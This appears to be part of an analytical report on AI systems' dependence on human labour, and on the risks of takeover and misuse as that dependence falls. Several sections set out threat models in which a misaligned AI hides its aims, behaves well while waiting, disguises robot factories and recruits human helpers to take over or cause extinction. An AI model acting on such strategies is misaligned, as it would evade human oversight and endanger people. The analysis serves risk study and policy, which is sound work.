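Lee's best argument about tacit knowledge is a thought experiment in which a chip industry loses all its staff. He says thousands of people in Taiwan each know very specific things, such as the settings one machine needs to avoid a particular fault. The rest of humanity has plenty of intelligence and billions of hands, yet he thinks it might need decades to restart the plants. Good robots and a clever AI system would therefore not be enough either.

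A restart could be so slow because small error rates compound over hundreds of steps. Suppose a chip goes through 500 steps, and each has a 99 percent chance of leaving it undamaged. Only 0.99^500, or 0.7 percent, of the chips would work. At 99.9 percent per step, 61 percent would. A new crew could therefore be good at every step and still produce almost no working chips. A wafer takes about three months to go through the plant, so 20 rounds of corrections, one after another, would take five years. AI systems could shorten this by testing steps separately and trying many settings at once, but some faults appear only in the finished chip.

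The experiment is less convincing if AI systems have already learned the work beside the staff, as Cotra expects. Lee isn't sure companies would find this profitable. He thinks plants have probably automated most of their routine work already and keep people mainly to fix machines, so replacing them might save wages without making a plant much faster. Cotra answers that the profit would come from building more plants. Clara Collier, who moderated the debate, added that a lack of trained people already holds back chipmaking in the United States. If she is right, companies would gain most from recording the knowledge that is hardest to pass on, which supports Cotra's view.

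*Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk* (Brent and McKelvey, 2025) argues that tacit knowledge has also been a weaker barrier in some other fields than experts assumed. It cites a Norwegian ultranationalist who carried out complex chemical syntheses, which shows that a determined person can sometimes do without an expert teacher. But he needed to succeed only once, so his case is weaker evidence about chip plants, where hundreds of steps must work every day.

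### Killing the maintainers

Yudkowsky has written that losing a conflict with a powerful AI system could look like everyone on Earth falling dead in the same second. AI Impacts replied in a post that an AI system that did this in a world like ours would probably doom itself, because people run the power stations and make the spare parts. The processors in data centres last about five to seven years, and only a few companies, scattered around the world, can do each stage of making new ones.

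An AI system might believe it could learn all these jobs, but unless it tried them, it would be staking its future on untested skills. If it did try them, people would have a good chance of noticing, because it is much easier to detect an AI system making chips or running its own grid than one lying about its aims.

The argument can be put as a comparison. Let p be the chance that the system could keep itself going after killing everyone, and w the chance that it would achieve its aims by waiting. A system that cared only about those aims would attack if

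p > w

At present p is close to zero. Practice would raise p, but would lower w if people noticed. The deterrent also depends on the system expecting to gain something by waiting. A system that expected its developers to replace it next month might put w at 1 percent, and a 2 percent chance of surviving alone would look better than waiting.

One reader objected that AI Impacts had not tried to solve these problems from the AI system's point of view, and had missed some obvious partial solutions. The objection is fair, because the system would not have to replace the whole supply chain at once. It could run fewer copies of itself, at sites with their own solar panels, and keep using existing chips. If 10 million chips failed at random after an average of six years, about 360,000 would still work after 20 years, which would give the system two decades to learn how to make new ones. It would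 still need robots that could maintain the sites and begin rebuilding, which no present robots could do, but it would need far fewer robots than there are workers in an entire industry.

### What extinction would require

The researcher Alexey Turchin makes a similar argument in *AI-kills-everyone scenarios require robotic infrastructure, but not necessarily nanotech*. Without robots, an AI system could rule by enslaving people, or it could kill everyone and itself. To kill everyone and rule afterwards, it would need robots and factories that work without people.

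Nanotechnology would suit this purpose best because it might be quick to build and hard to see. Turchin also describes a slower route that needs neither nanotechnology nor superintelligence. An AI system gains power in one country with the help of human allies, builds a robot industry there, and attacks other countries only once the industry is ready. Until then, other countries could discover and destroy the factories. Turchin guesses that building this industry might take about a year, though he thinks it would have to grow to roughly the size of the world economy. Binder's calculations suggest that one year is far too short, because even the first doubling of a fully automated economy would probably take several years. The AI system would have to hide the factories' purpose throughout, which would be easier if they looked like an ordinary business.

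RAND, an American research organisation, studied extinction more directly in 2025. Michael Vermeer, who led the work, describes it in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* His team's starting hypothesis was that no one could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat, because people are too adaptable, numerous and scattered. Even a disease that killed 99.99 percent of them would leave more than 800,000 alive, and a few thousand might be enough for the species to recover. Of the three threats they considered, the researchers concluded that nuclear war would probably leave survivors, but they could not rule out extinction by disease or climate change.

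In every case, the AI system would need four things:

- the aim of causing extinction
- control of the physical systems that create the threat
- the ability to persuade people to help, and to hide what it was doing
- the ability to carry on without people.

The last requirement strengthens the case that dependence protects people. AI Impacts argues that an AI system would not want to destroy its own support. Vermeer argues that it would have to keep operating while society collapsed, to find the survivors. Even an AI system indifferent to its own survival would therefore fail if it lost power too soon. *Why They Disagree* (2025), an analysis of disagreements about AI risk, records a similar argument from one sceptic, who expects superintelligence to arrive before AI that can sustain itself. The sceptic argues that if a superintelligence brought down civilisation before it could sustain itself,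 it would die out and some people would survive.

But lasting long enough to finish an attack is much easier than reaching Cotra's milestone of growing indefinitely. Stored parts and a modest number of robots might be enough for a few years. An AI system that already controlled the world could also wait and make people build the missing machines first. Extinction is also very hard to cause. The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025) reports that RAND's study found AI could still cause considerable devastation if someone programmed it to do so and gave it enough access and authority.

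### Where the deterrent fails

An AI system that needs people has a reason to keep them alive and working, but no reason to leave them in charge. Cotra thinks AI systems could take over and keep control while still relying on people for important physical tasks. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) suggests that such a system could secretly influence leaders and public opinion, pay people and companies, or hack critical infrastructure. Many people will take paid work from an AI system without much persuasion, as RentAHuman and Luna's shop showed.

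Takeover could therefore come long before extinction became possible. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes the researcher David Dalrymple, who put an irrecoverable loss of control one to five years away and extinction 10 to 20 years away. The dates are one person's guess, but the order follows from the argument about dependence. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, also treat the two outcomes separately. People could permanently lose influence over the future yet stay alive and even prosper, whereas anyone arguing that AI could cause extinction also has to explain why scattered survivors could not adapt.

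The deterrent also works only if the AI system cares about the distant future. AI Impacts acknowledges this, but replies that a system without long-term goals would have less reason to seize the world's resources. That is a good answer for a system that would kill to gain power, but it does not cover one that a malicious person has told to do harm, or one that could achieve its aim before the electricity failed. Vermeer's last requirement would still make it hard for such a system to kill everyone, but billions of people could die in the attempt.

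The most serious weakness is that people may build the missing industry themselves. Cotra expects AI companies, chip plants and their equipment suppliers to automate as soon as they can, and doubts that regulation, habit or physical bottlenecks would delay them by more than a couple of years once AI systems had the necessary abilities. AI Impacts relied on people noticing an AI system's tests, but in Cotra's scenario companies would run the tests themselves and advertise the results. Few people would see a warning in the first chip plant to run for a year without staff, because it would be a commercial success. A misaligned AI would only have to behave well and wait. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* argues that bargains with an AI system would also probably last only until the system could take over.

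Dependence on people therefore seems more likely to delay an attack than to prevent one. The delay is very valuable if people use it to find out which AI systems are misaligned, or to decide to keep some essential jobs for themselves.

### From tens of millions of people to none

Cotra guesses that today's AI systems need tens of millions of people, and a rough check using the IEA's figures given earlier suggests this is plausible. Equipment and electricity cost about $9 to $11 billion a year per gigawatt, so the 17 GW of AI data centres the IEA tracks cost roughly $150 to $190 billion a year. The average worker worldwide produces about $30,000 a year, so this takes the work of 5 or 6 million people. The number who would have to stay at work is probably higher, because a copper mine can't run with only the few miners whose copper goes to data centres, and all these workers need food and medical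 care.

If an AI system needed **tens of millions** of workers, a takeover would have to leave most of the economy running. The system could hardly guard that many people across many countries alone, so it would have to rule through governments and companies, and many workers might not know whom they were serving. Winning over those institutions would take time and give people many chances to notice, which makes a takeover less likely.

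Workers would have enormous power if they went on strike together, but one worker who refused alone would achieve almost nothing. A general strike would also hurt the strikers, because the power stations that supply AI systems also supply homes and hospitals. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) warns that switching AI off will do more and more damage as companies and armies rely on it. *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (2026) uses a formal model to show how people could lose the ability to do without AI. Keeping up independent skills takes effort and helps only when AI fails. If failures are rare, too few people keep those skills to restrain AI systems. The model is very simplified, but something similar happens when people stop learning phone numbers because their phones store them.

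If AI systems needed **about a million people**, one country could supply the whole workforce, so an AI system would need to control or ally itself with only one government. Takeover would be easier and could come as soon as the industry had moved there. The workers might have little freedom to refuse, though other governments could still cut off supplies or attack. Lee doubts that the work could be concentrated like this, because if a mineral comes from a mine in Chile, someone has to be there to do what robots can't. For the same reason, he rejects Cotra's suggestion that millions of robots might need only thousands of people.

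Cotra thinks that once an AI system needs only thousands or hundreds of people, a small group of willing or coerced helpers could make a takeover possible. If the work needed no special skills, a system looking for 1,000 helpers would have to win over about one person in eight million. Paying each of them $100,000 a year would cost $100 million a year, which a medium-sized company could afford. They could also live on a single site under guard. The system could then take over quickly and openly, by force, because almost everyone would have lost the power to stop it by refusing to cooperate. It would also have little to deter it from mass killing, since it could spare the few people it needed.

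The last step, to needing no people at all, matters more for extinction than for takeover. An AI system would then lose no labour by killing everyone, although it might not want to. People could still try to switch off or destroy its machines, but they could no longer stop it by refusing to work. In her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence, Cotra describes a later stage at which people would only get in the way of making chips and power stations, and every country would rely on a fully automated military. She thinks AI systems could then take over easily if they wanted to.

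Yamakawa suggests that people might deliberately delay AI systems' self-sufficiency to keep their bargaining power, but warns that this could create conflict with AI systems that wanted to survive. The delay would also have to cover the stage when AI systems still need people, but only a few. A rule that kept 500 people working in the world's chip plants would leave AI systems nominally dependent on people, but it would give bargaining power only to those 500 and whoever controlled them.

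### Counting the people who matter

Cotra would like someone to map the whole AI industry, recording what people and robots do at each stage, and to track how many people AI systems could lose without being affected. The formula for an economy of many sectors offers a starting point. If y lists what data centres buy in a year to replace worn-out equipment and keep running, and l is the number of workers per dollar of output in each sector, then

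people employed = l(I − A − D)⁻¹y

where A and D are the tables of materials and replacements from the previous section. This traces the work back through chip plants and steelworks to the mines. But it counts the people who do the work now, many of whom AI systems could do without, and it leaves out those who feed and house them.

A useful count would also have to state how long the AI systems must last without people:

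| Time without people | Work that AI systems and robots would have to do |
|---|---|
| A week | Keep the grid stable, supply fuel and fix cooling faults |
| A year | Replace broken parts from existing stocks |
| Ten years | Replace most of the chips, from storage or new production |
| Indefinitely | Run the mines, the chip plants and the factories that equip them |

The number of people AI systems need also depends on how many copies are running. If the number of copies doubled while each copy needed half as many people, the total number of people needed would stay the same. An AI system whose only goal was survival could reduce that number by shutting down most copies. Researchers should therefore estimate both the workforce behind today's industry and the smallest workforce that could keep some AI systems running and later let them grow.

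They would then need to record how replaceable each worker is. A thousand people who carry boxes give humanity much less bargaining power than a thousand who can repair a lithography machine, unless an AI system could talk a beginner through the repair. The count should include how long it takes to train a replacement, where the work has to happen, and who could order the worker to do it.

The best test would be to remove people from a real plant. Planned Obsolescence measures automation by how much output an industry would lose without people. The first threshold, which Cotra calls adequacy, comes when the loss falls below 100 percent and machines can barely keep production going alone. A chip company could keep its staff out of one production line for a day, then a month, and publish how much output fell and which fault eventually required someone to go in.

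For Cotra's ten-year forecast to come true through steady progress, the number of people needed would have to halve about every eight months, because going from 30 million to 1,000 takes about 15 halvings. The fall could also come late and suddenly, if one general-purpose robot learned many of the remaining jobs at once. A yearly count of the people needed would give little warning of a sudden fall unless it was combined with test results showing what the newest robots could do.

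## What cheap machine labour would change in war, politics and misuse

Cheap machine labour would change what people can do to one another, even if every AI system obeyed its owner. Governments have needed workers to make weapons and soldiers to use them, and criminal groups have needed skilled members and willing suppliers. Any of these people can refuse to help or warn others, but machines that replace them would make it easier for governments and criminal groups to act without their help.

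### Arms without workers

American war planners funded early versions of the tables Binder uses for his growth rates because they wanted to know how fast industry could switch to making arms. He argues that an automated economy would outproduce any rival in every kind of weapon, with no defence workers and fewer and fewer soldiers. A country with few people could then field more firepower than a populous one that still relied on human labour.

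Industrial output alone does not win wars. The United States lost in Vietnam to an opponent that had very little industry and got its heavy weapons from allies. But American voters had also grown tired of seeing soldiers die, and an army of machines would weaken that restraint.

Output already matters a great deal in drone warfare. Denain and Rivière report an output of more than 2 million drones a year for Ukraine, which is about 5,500 a day, or five or six for every kilometre of a front roughly 1,000 kilometres long. A person steers most small attack drones through a video link, and an enemy who jams the link can make the drone miss. Both armies have therefore begun to use software that keeps a drone on its target without a signal for the last part of its flight. Software that could handle the whole flight would also reduce the need for trained pilots, and factory output would then be the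 main limit.

The same war shows that higher output does not guarantee victory. Russia's economy is about ten times the size of Ukraine's, yet Ukraine kept most of its territory through years of fighting, with money and weapons from abroad. Cheap drones helped Ukraine but also made it dependent on foreign suppliers of parts.

### What a head start is worth

Binder writes that in an economy that doubles every year, a two-year head start means four times the production. More generally, if two countries grow equally fast and one starts L years earlier, its output relative to the other's is

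advantage = R × 2^(L/T)

where R is the ratio of their sizes at the outset and T is the doubling time. A country that began at a quarter of its rival's size would only draw level with a two-year lead. And while both keep doubling at the same pace, the ratio never grows.

The fourfold figure also describes a late stage. In one of Binder's runs for the build-out, the first doubling takes 4.3 years and the second takes 2.3. The top two rows of the table use that run and assume steady growth within each doubling and countries of equal size.

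| Stage | Advantage from a two-year head start |
|---|---|
| Leader has just doubled its output (year 4.3) | 1.4 times |
| Leader has just doubled it again (year 6.6) | 1.8 times |
| Both countries double every two years | 2 times |
| Both countries double every year | 4 times |

The leader would therefore have less than twice its rival's total output for more than six years. But total output is a poor measure of how much equipment an army can get. Machinery and metal production double within months in Binder's model, so the leader could be far ahead in robots and drones even when its economy was only 40 percent larger.

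### Could one country outgrow the rest?

A lead would grow by itself if larger economies grew faster. In Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), a post he calls speculative, Davidson considers whether full automation would have this effect, because more output would buy more machine labour, which would produce more output. He illustrates it with

Y(t) = Y₀ / (1 − kY₀t)

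where Y₀ is a country's starting output and k sets how strongly size raises growth. Suppose the larger of two countries starts out growing at 5 percent a year and the other is half its size. After ten years the larger has doubled and the smaller has grown by a third, so a lead of 2 to 1 has become 3 to 1. After 18 years it is 11 to 1. (The formula gives infinite output in year 20, so it can describe only part of the path.)

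Trade weakens the argument, because countries that trade freely grow more like one large economy. The United States has about a quarter of world output, so the rest of the world could form a bloc and outgrow it. Davidson concludes that a country or bloc would need to start with more than half of world output. He thinks the United States might reach that share through its lead in AI, since Britain's share rose eightfold during the Industrial Revolution. The United States and its allies already have more than half, though members of a winning bloc would have reason to fear that a smaller group among them might later outgrow the rest in the same way.

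No country makes everything it needs. Davidson imagines that a sudden end to trade might cut every country's output to a third of its previous level, which would leave the leader's share of world output unchanged, and he thinks a fast-growing country might accept the loss. Assuming equal losses favours the leader, because a country that lost access to lithography machines or precision gears could suffer much more than one that lost access to American software.

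The objection he finds most convincing is that others would copy the leader. American AI systems would be worth most where there were factories and workers for them to direct, and most of those are outside the United States. An AI system might teach German workers to build robots in German plants, and those robots would stay in Germany. Anyone who bought a robot could take it apart to learn how it was made. Preventing this would require a large, coordinated effort against the wishes of companies that wanted to sell.

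A commenter on the LessWrong copy, *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world*, replies that leaks would stop once AI systems did the research and no human knew the secrets. He thinks even a small nation could outgrow everyone else with a head start of years, or perhaps months, if nobody attacked it or imposed a very strict trade embargo. That is a lot to assume, and if software progress slowed while factories still had years of growth ahead, other countries could obtain similar AI systems and build their own factories.

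Davidson leaves military action aside, but the build-out starts slowly enough to give rivals years to attack it. New mines, power stations and factories are visible from space, and destroying a large transformer may cause a delay of two or three years. Sabotage would work best early, before the leader had spare plants and thousands of robots to repair the damage, but it would invite retaliation against the saboteur's own industry.

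Nuclear weapons protect a country that has fallen far behind, since it needs only a few of them to reach their targets. If it launches 200 warheads at a rival with two independent layers of defence, each of which stops 95 percent of what reaches it, each warhead has a 1 in 400 chance of getting through. The chance that at least one gets through is about 39 percent (1 − 0.9975^200). A vast industry could build more layers, or enough sensors to find missile launchers and submarines before they fire, so deterrence might not last indefinitely. But real layers often share weaknesses, and a leader would have to be extremely confident in such a defence before relying on it.

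In the Forethought podcast *When will AI transform the physical world?*, Davidson and the philosopher William MacAskill discuss a shorter path to dominance. They suggest that producing twice as much as a rival could mean a 30-year lead in technology. The number may come from how long countries have recently taken to double their output, which is about 30 years. The rule works poorly for comparing countries, since Germany's economy is several times the size of the Netherlands' but Germany is not decades ahead in technology. Doubling output through better machines would matter more than doubling it by having more of everything.

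The podcast also raises the possibility that an authoritarian state could lose the race to AGI but still win the industrial race. This seems plausible, since China can build robot factories much faster than most Western countries. A broad bloc could probably outgrow the rest of the world economically if it held together and guarded its technology. A single country would find this much harder, and even economic dominance would not let it safely conquer nuclear-armed rivals.

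### Rulers who need neither workers nor soldiers

Automation would shift power inside countries too. Binder argues that governments have always needed citizens as taxpayers and soldiers, and that this need has helped keep them accountable. In rich countries, personal income tax and social contributions bring in about half of tax revenue. If most income came from machines, a government would have to tax the machines' owners, and would have more reason to listen to them than to everyone else. Binder compares the result to an oil state, where rulers can ignore people whose taxes they do not need.

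Research on oil states partly supports this comparison. *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (2001), by the political scientist Michael Ross, compared 113 countries and found that those that relied more on oil exports tended to be less democratic. Ross's evidence suggested that low taxes, generous spending and larger security forces partly explained this. A 2011 study by Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo followed countries over much longer periods and found that rising reliance on oil and minerals did not generally make them more authoritarian. Jørgen Andersen and Ross replied in 2014 that the effect appears only from about 1980, after many governments had taken control of oil income from foreign companies.

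If that answer is right, the outcome depends on who receives the income. Norway already had a strong parliament and honest tax offices when it found oil, and it stayed democratic. Countries that settle who owns the machines and how they are taxed before most people lose their wages might also stay democratic.

Even an oil state needs people. In late 1978, striking oil workers in Iran cut off most of the country's exports and helped bring down the Shah. Police and soldiers can also refuse to fire on a crowd. A fully automated state would have neither problem, so the oil comparison may understate the danger. Davidson describes a small group that stages a coup and then uses obedient AI systems to run the government and the economy. Such a group would not have to persuade thousands of officials to keep working.

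However, pensioners neither work nor fight, and elected governments take great care not to offend them. Voting clearly gives people some power that does not depend on their labour. But pensioners live in a society that still depends on their children's work, and nobody knows how well elections would hold up if the government needed almost none of its voters to work or fight.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) argues that people could lose control without a coup or any single dramatic advance in AI. Each company or ministry that replaces people with AI gains an advantage, so competition pushes the others to follow. People then gradually lose influence over the economy, culture and the state, and each loss makes the next harder to resist. Kulveit and colleagues think this could end in an existential catastrophe, in which humanity permanently loses its influence over the future,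 and that preventing it would take regulation, international coordination and much new research.

*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises this account and a similar one by Atoosa Kasirzadeh for combining a gradual loss of human power with uninterrupted progress in AI. That combination does look hard to sustain. People who are losing their livelihoods may strike, riot or vote for a ban, and companies whose customers have no wages may stop investing. Americans have already blocked or delayed many data centres, though few of them had lost anything to AI. But protest works best while the economy still needs the protesters, and if their power declines slowly, they may see no obvious moment to begin.

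### Small groups with better tools

Large plots are hard to keep secret. If each member independently has a 5 percent chance of exposing the plan, a group of 20 has about a 36 percent chance of keeping it hidden (0.95^20), while a group of three has about an 86 percent chance. Machines that replaced the other 17 would remove a safeguard that costs governments nothing, even if they worked no better than people.

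Robots could also lower the skill required for misuse, as 3D printers already do. Cloud laboratories run automated experiments for remote customers, who don't need manual laboratory skills. General-purpose robots could eventually remove the need for manual skill in work that no laboratory or machine shop would accept.

AI's advice is improving faster than the ability to carry it out. According to The Decoder's *AI can now coach amateur virologists*, AI systems outperform virologists with doctorates on questions about laboratory procedures. But AI made little measurable difference to beginners' laboratory work in the trial described earlier, and Ginkgo's automated laboratory still needed staff. A small group would still have to obtain materials, test whether its product worked, and find a way to use it without getting caught.

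People who own their equipment avoid a supplier's questions but leave other traces, such as rent, deliveries, waste and power bills. These traces do not always lead to quick discovery. Mondaq's *Biotechnology And National Security* describes a laboratory in California that held infectious agents and mice without the required licences or safety oversight. The case shows that such a laboratory can go unnoticed in an ordinary building, though it is weak evidence of whether one could produce a weapon.

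### When defence gains more than attack

The same machines could make vaccines, masks, air filters and spare parts for power stations. Binder expects that within a decade or so of full automation, the world could afford to give everyone the living standard of a wealthy American, which would include such protection. But attack and defence might not benefit equally, even if both became cheaper by the same percentage.

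Suppose a reusable respirator costs $30, so that one for each of 340 million Americans costs about $10 billion. Halving the price saves about $5 billion and makes the purchase easier to defend in a budget. Suppose also that an attack costs $2 million. Halving that cost could increase the number of possible attackers, because some groups that could not afford $2 million might be able to afford $1 million.

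Cheap machine labour helps defence more when the product works against many threats and can be made in advance. A respirator filters a new virus as well as an old one and needs no new trial. Faster production also helps, because if infections double every ten days, equipment that arrives 30 days earlier arrives when the outbreak is one eighth the size. Cheap labour helps less with vaccines, because machines can fill vials faster but people still have to take part in trials. Factories that had already practised switching to a new vaccine would at least remove the delay after approval.

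In war, whether the attacker or the defender has the advantage depends on what each side has to replace. An air-defence missile can cost millions of dollars, and a defender who fires one at every cheap drone soon runs out. Cheap interceptor drones shift the advantage to the defender, as do robots that can repair a substation overnight. The attacker keeps the advantage where one success is enough and the defender must protect every target.

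All of this assumes that someone pays for the protection. According to 王 (2026), in *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定*, the immunologist Gigi Gronvall wants more spending on vaccine development and hospital readiness, which would help against both natural and deliberate outbreaks. Governments have to agree to fund such protection in next year's budget, while attackers don't need anyone else's agreement to act.

### Screening DNA orders

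Governments can also limit misuse at points where a plan needs a physical product. DNA synthesis is the most developed example. Biologists order custom DNA from specialised companies, many of which check each order against known dangerous sequences before filling it. In June 2026 the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind were among those who asked the US government to make this screening compulsory.

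On 5 November the White House issued a policy that partly addresses this. *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, from the non-profit Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), describes the policy's terms. Anyone who receives federal money for life sciences must buy synthetic DNA and RNA, and the benchtop machines that make them, from certified suppliers. These suppliers must check their customers and screen every order of 50 or more nucleotides, the units of DNA. New benchtop machines must refuse jobs that an approved screening program has not authorised. Violators can lose their funding and be ineligible for more for up to five years. The policy takes full effect in October 2027.

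These rules should stop a careless or poorly informed buyer from getting a listed sequence through a certified supplier. They cost relatively little. *Competitive Compliance* (Hovde, Weathers and Franz, 2026) cites a British analysis that found about £3.50 in security benefits for every £1 spent, though that kind of estimate depends heavily on a guess about how likely an attack is. Many respondents quoted in *Enhancing Gene Synthesis Security*, a US government framework, said the largest expense was paying experts to review false alarms. Screening also delays some honest orders, and a company that turns one away may lose it to a competitor that does not screen, a complaint Gammack makes on the suppliers' behalf in *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System*.

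The main gap is that the policy does not cover privately funded buyers. Two bills in Congress, S. 3741 and H.R. 10197, could extend screening to the whole American market. A national law would still not cover foreign suppliers, and China has about 34 percent of the world's providers, according to ChinaTalk's *How the US and China Can Cooperate on AI Biorisk*. *Compounding Asymmetries in Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* (Zakaria, Peresson and colleagues, 2026) finds that many providers in poorer countries have no explicit duty to screen. The European Union's proposed Biotech Act includes new biosecurity safeguards, but in June it had not yet reached formal scrutiny in Parliament, according to Mondaq's *Bridging The Gap*. Hopkins is more hopeful in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (2026), because foreign companies that want American customers may adopt American rules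 without a treaty.

*Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (Monrad, Schmitt and Alexanian, 2026) gives the non-profit Sentinel Bio's targets for 2030. It wants more than 80 percent of companies to screen orders, and 90 percent of providers to recognise dangerous sequences in realistic tests. If both figures held and a buyer picked a company at random, a dangerous order would fail about 72 percent of the time (0.8 × 0.9). A buyer who knew which companies did not screen could order from one of them, so Sentinel Bio also wants to keep that information uncertain.

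Technology may weaken screening as well. Monrad and colleagues write that new ways of assembling genes from short pieces have made gene-length screening insufficient on its own, and that many current screening methods may not withstand AI agents without further work. They are developing fixes but admit that screening could become less robust than they had hoped. Screening is still worth having, because even an imperfect check forces an attacker to know more and take more risks, but it should not be the only check.

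### Checking who hires a laboratory

A laboratory that runs experiments for strangers could supply the hands-on skill that a small group lacks. The November policy, as NTI describes it, sets requirements for the sale of DNA and synthesis machines, but not for laboratories that take outside orders. SIPRI (2025), a peace research institute in Stockholm, warns that remotely run laboratories also create problems for export controls, because a customer abroad may use the equipment without ever receiving it.

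The cloud lab sector still seems small enough to supervise. *No there are not hundreds of cloud labs in biology* argues that claims about its size are exaggerated, and a RAND survey covered 15 organisations worldwide, according to Longterm Wiki's *Documenting Cloud Labs*. Checking customers and reviewing unusual projects would stop people who could not explain what they wanted or who gave false names, but it would also take staff time and slow down honest customers. *Implementing emerging customer screening standards for nucleic acid synthesis* suggests that suppliers could save effort by relying on already verified digital identities.

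Verifying a customer's identity does not reveal who will use the result. *Securing the U.S. nucleic acid synthesis industry* notes that one person often orders DNA for a whole research group, and that under earlier US guidance each company set its own criteria for accepting an order. Contract and automated laboratories would face the same difficulty. They might also see only one harmless-looking part of a project, unless they could share warnings. Sentinel Bio is starting a programme on these laboratories, which suggests that this work is at an early stage.

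### Keeping control of robot fleets

An attacker who takes over someone else's robot remotely gets its labour without buying it. In September 2025 the security researchers Andreas Makris and Kevin Finisterre published details of a flaw in the Bluetooth set-up of several Unitree robots. The flaw gave an intruder full control, and an infected robot could infect others nearby.

The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act covers most connected products sold in the EU. Since September 2026, makers have had to report weaknesses that attackers are exploiting, and the full security requirements begin in December 2027. Those requirements should remove the simplest openings, such as passwords that every unit shares. Makers will have to pay for years of updates, which is a burden for a start-up selling a few hundred machines.

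The act does not apply to purely military products. It also does little about someone who has legitimate access. A manufacturer that can update 100,000 robots overnight could misuse that power, and so could anyone who took over its update system. Releasing each update to 1 percent of the robots first would limit the damage if someone noticed the fault in time. A physical switch that cuts power to the motors and can't be overridden by software would help even if nobody noticed in time, but someone would have to be close enough to use it.

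### Export controls

Governments use export controls to keep equipment away from rivals. The United States restricts sales of advanced AI chips to China and transfers of goods to companies on its Entity List, a register of foreign parties that it considers a risk. In 2026 it also briefly controlled exports of an AI model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. China, in turn, requires licences to export rare-earth magnets.

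Such controls are most useful in the early years of an automated industry, while a few countries still supply the hardest parts. They could delay a rival's build-out but would not stop a country willing to spend years developing its own suppliers. Exporters lose sales, and other industries also lose if the rival retaliates. Controls on robots and laboratory equipment would also make vaccines and repairs more expensive in the targeted countries.

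Services are the largest gap in controls, because an AI system can direct workers in a foreign factory without any machine crossing a border. Davidson expects companies to compete fiercely for that business. Ordinary motors and cameras are also hard to control, because the same parts go into both vacuum cleaners and attack drones.

### Licensing automated plants

Factories already need building, environmental and safety permits. No country appears to require a separate licence for plants that can run without people. A government could introduce one for plants that make large numbers of robots or most of their own parts, and require the owner to report output, admit inspectors and keep people on site who can stop the machines.

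A licence of this kind would make it harder to secretly convert a civilian factory to making weapons. It would also show the public how quickly dependence on human labour was falling. Inspectors and spare staff would cost little compared with a plant worth billions of dollars, but the licence would become expensive if officials took years to approve each site or capped the number of sites. A company could still build in a country with looser rules, unless the main equipment suppliers insisted on the same rules everywhere.

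Licences would be least effective against governments, which would have the most to gain from robots. A government that wanted a robot army could exempt its own factories, and the public might never find out if the inspectors reported to the ministry that ran them. Courts, legislatures or foreign inspectors would also need the right to enter those factories, and they would have to secure it while the government still needed their cooperation.
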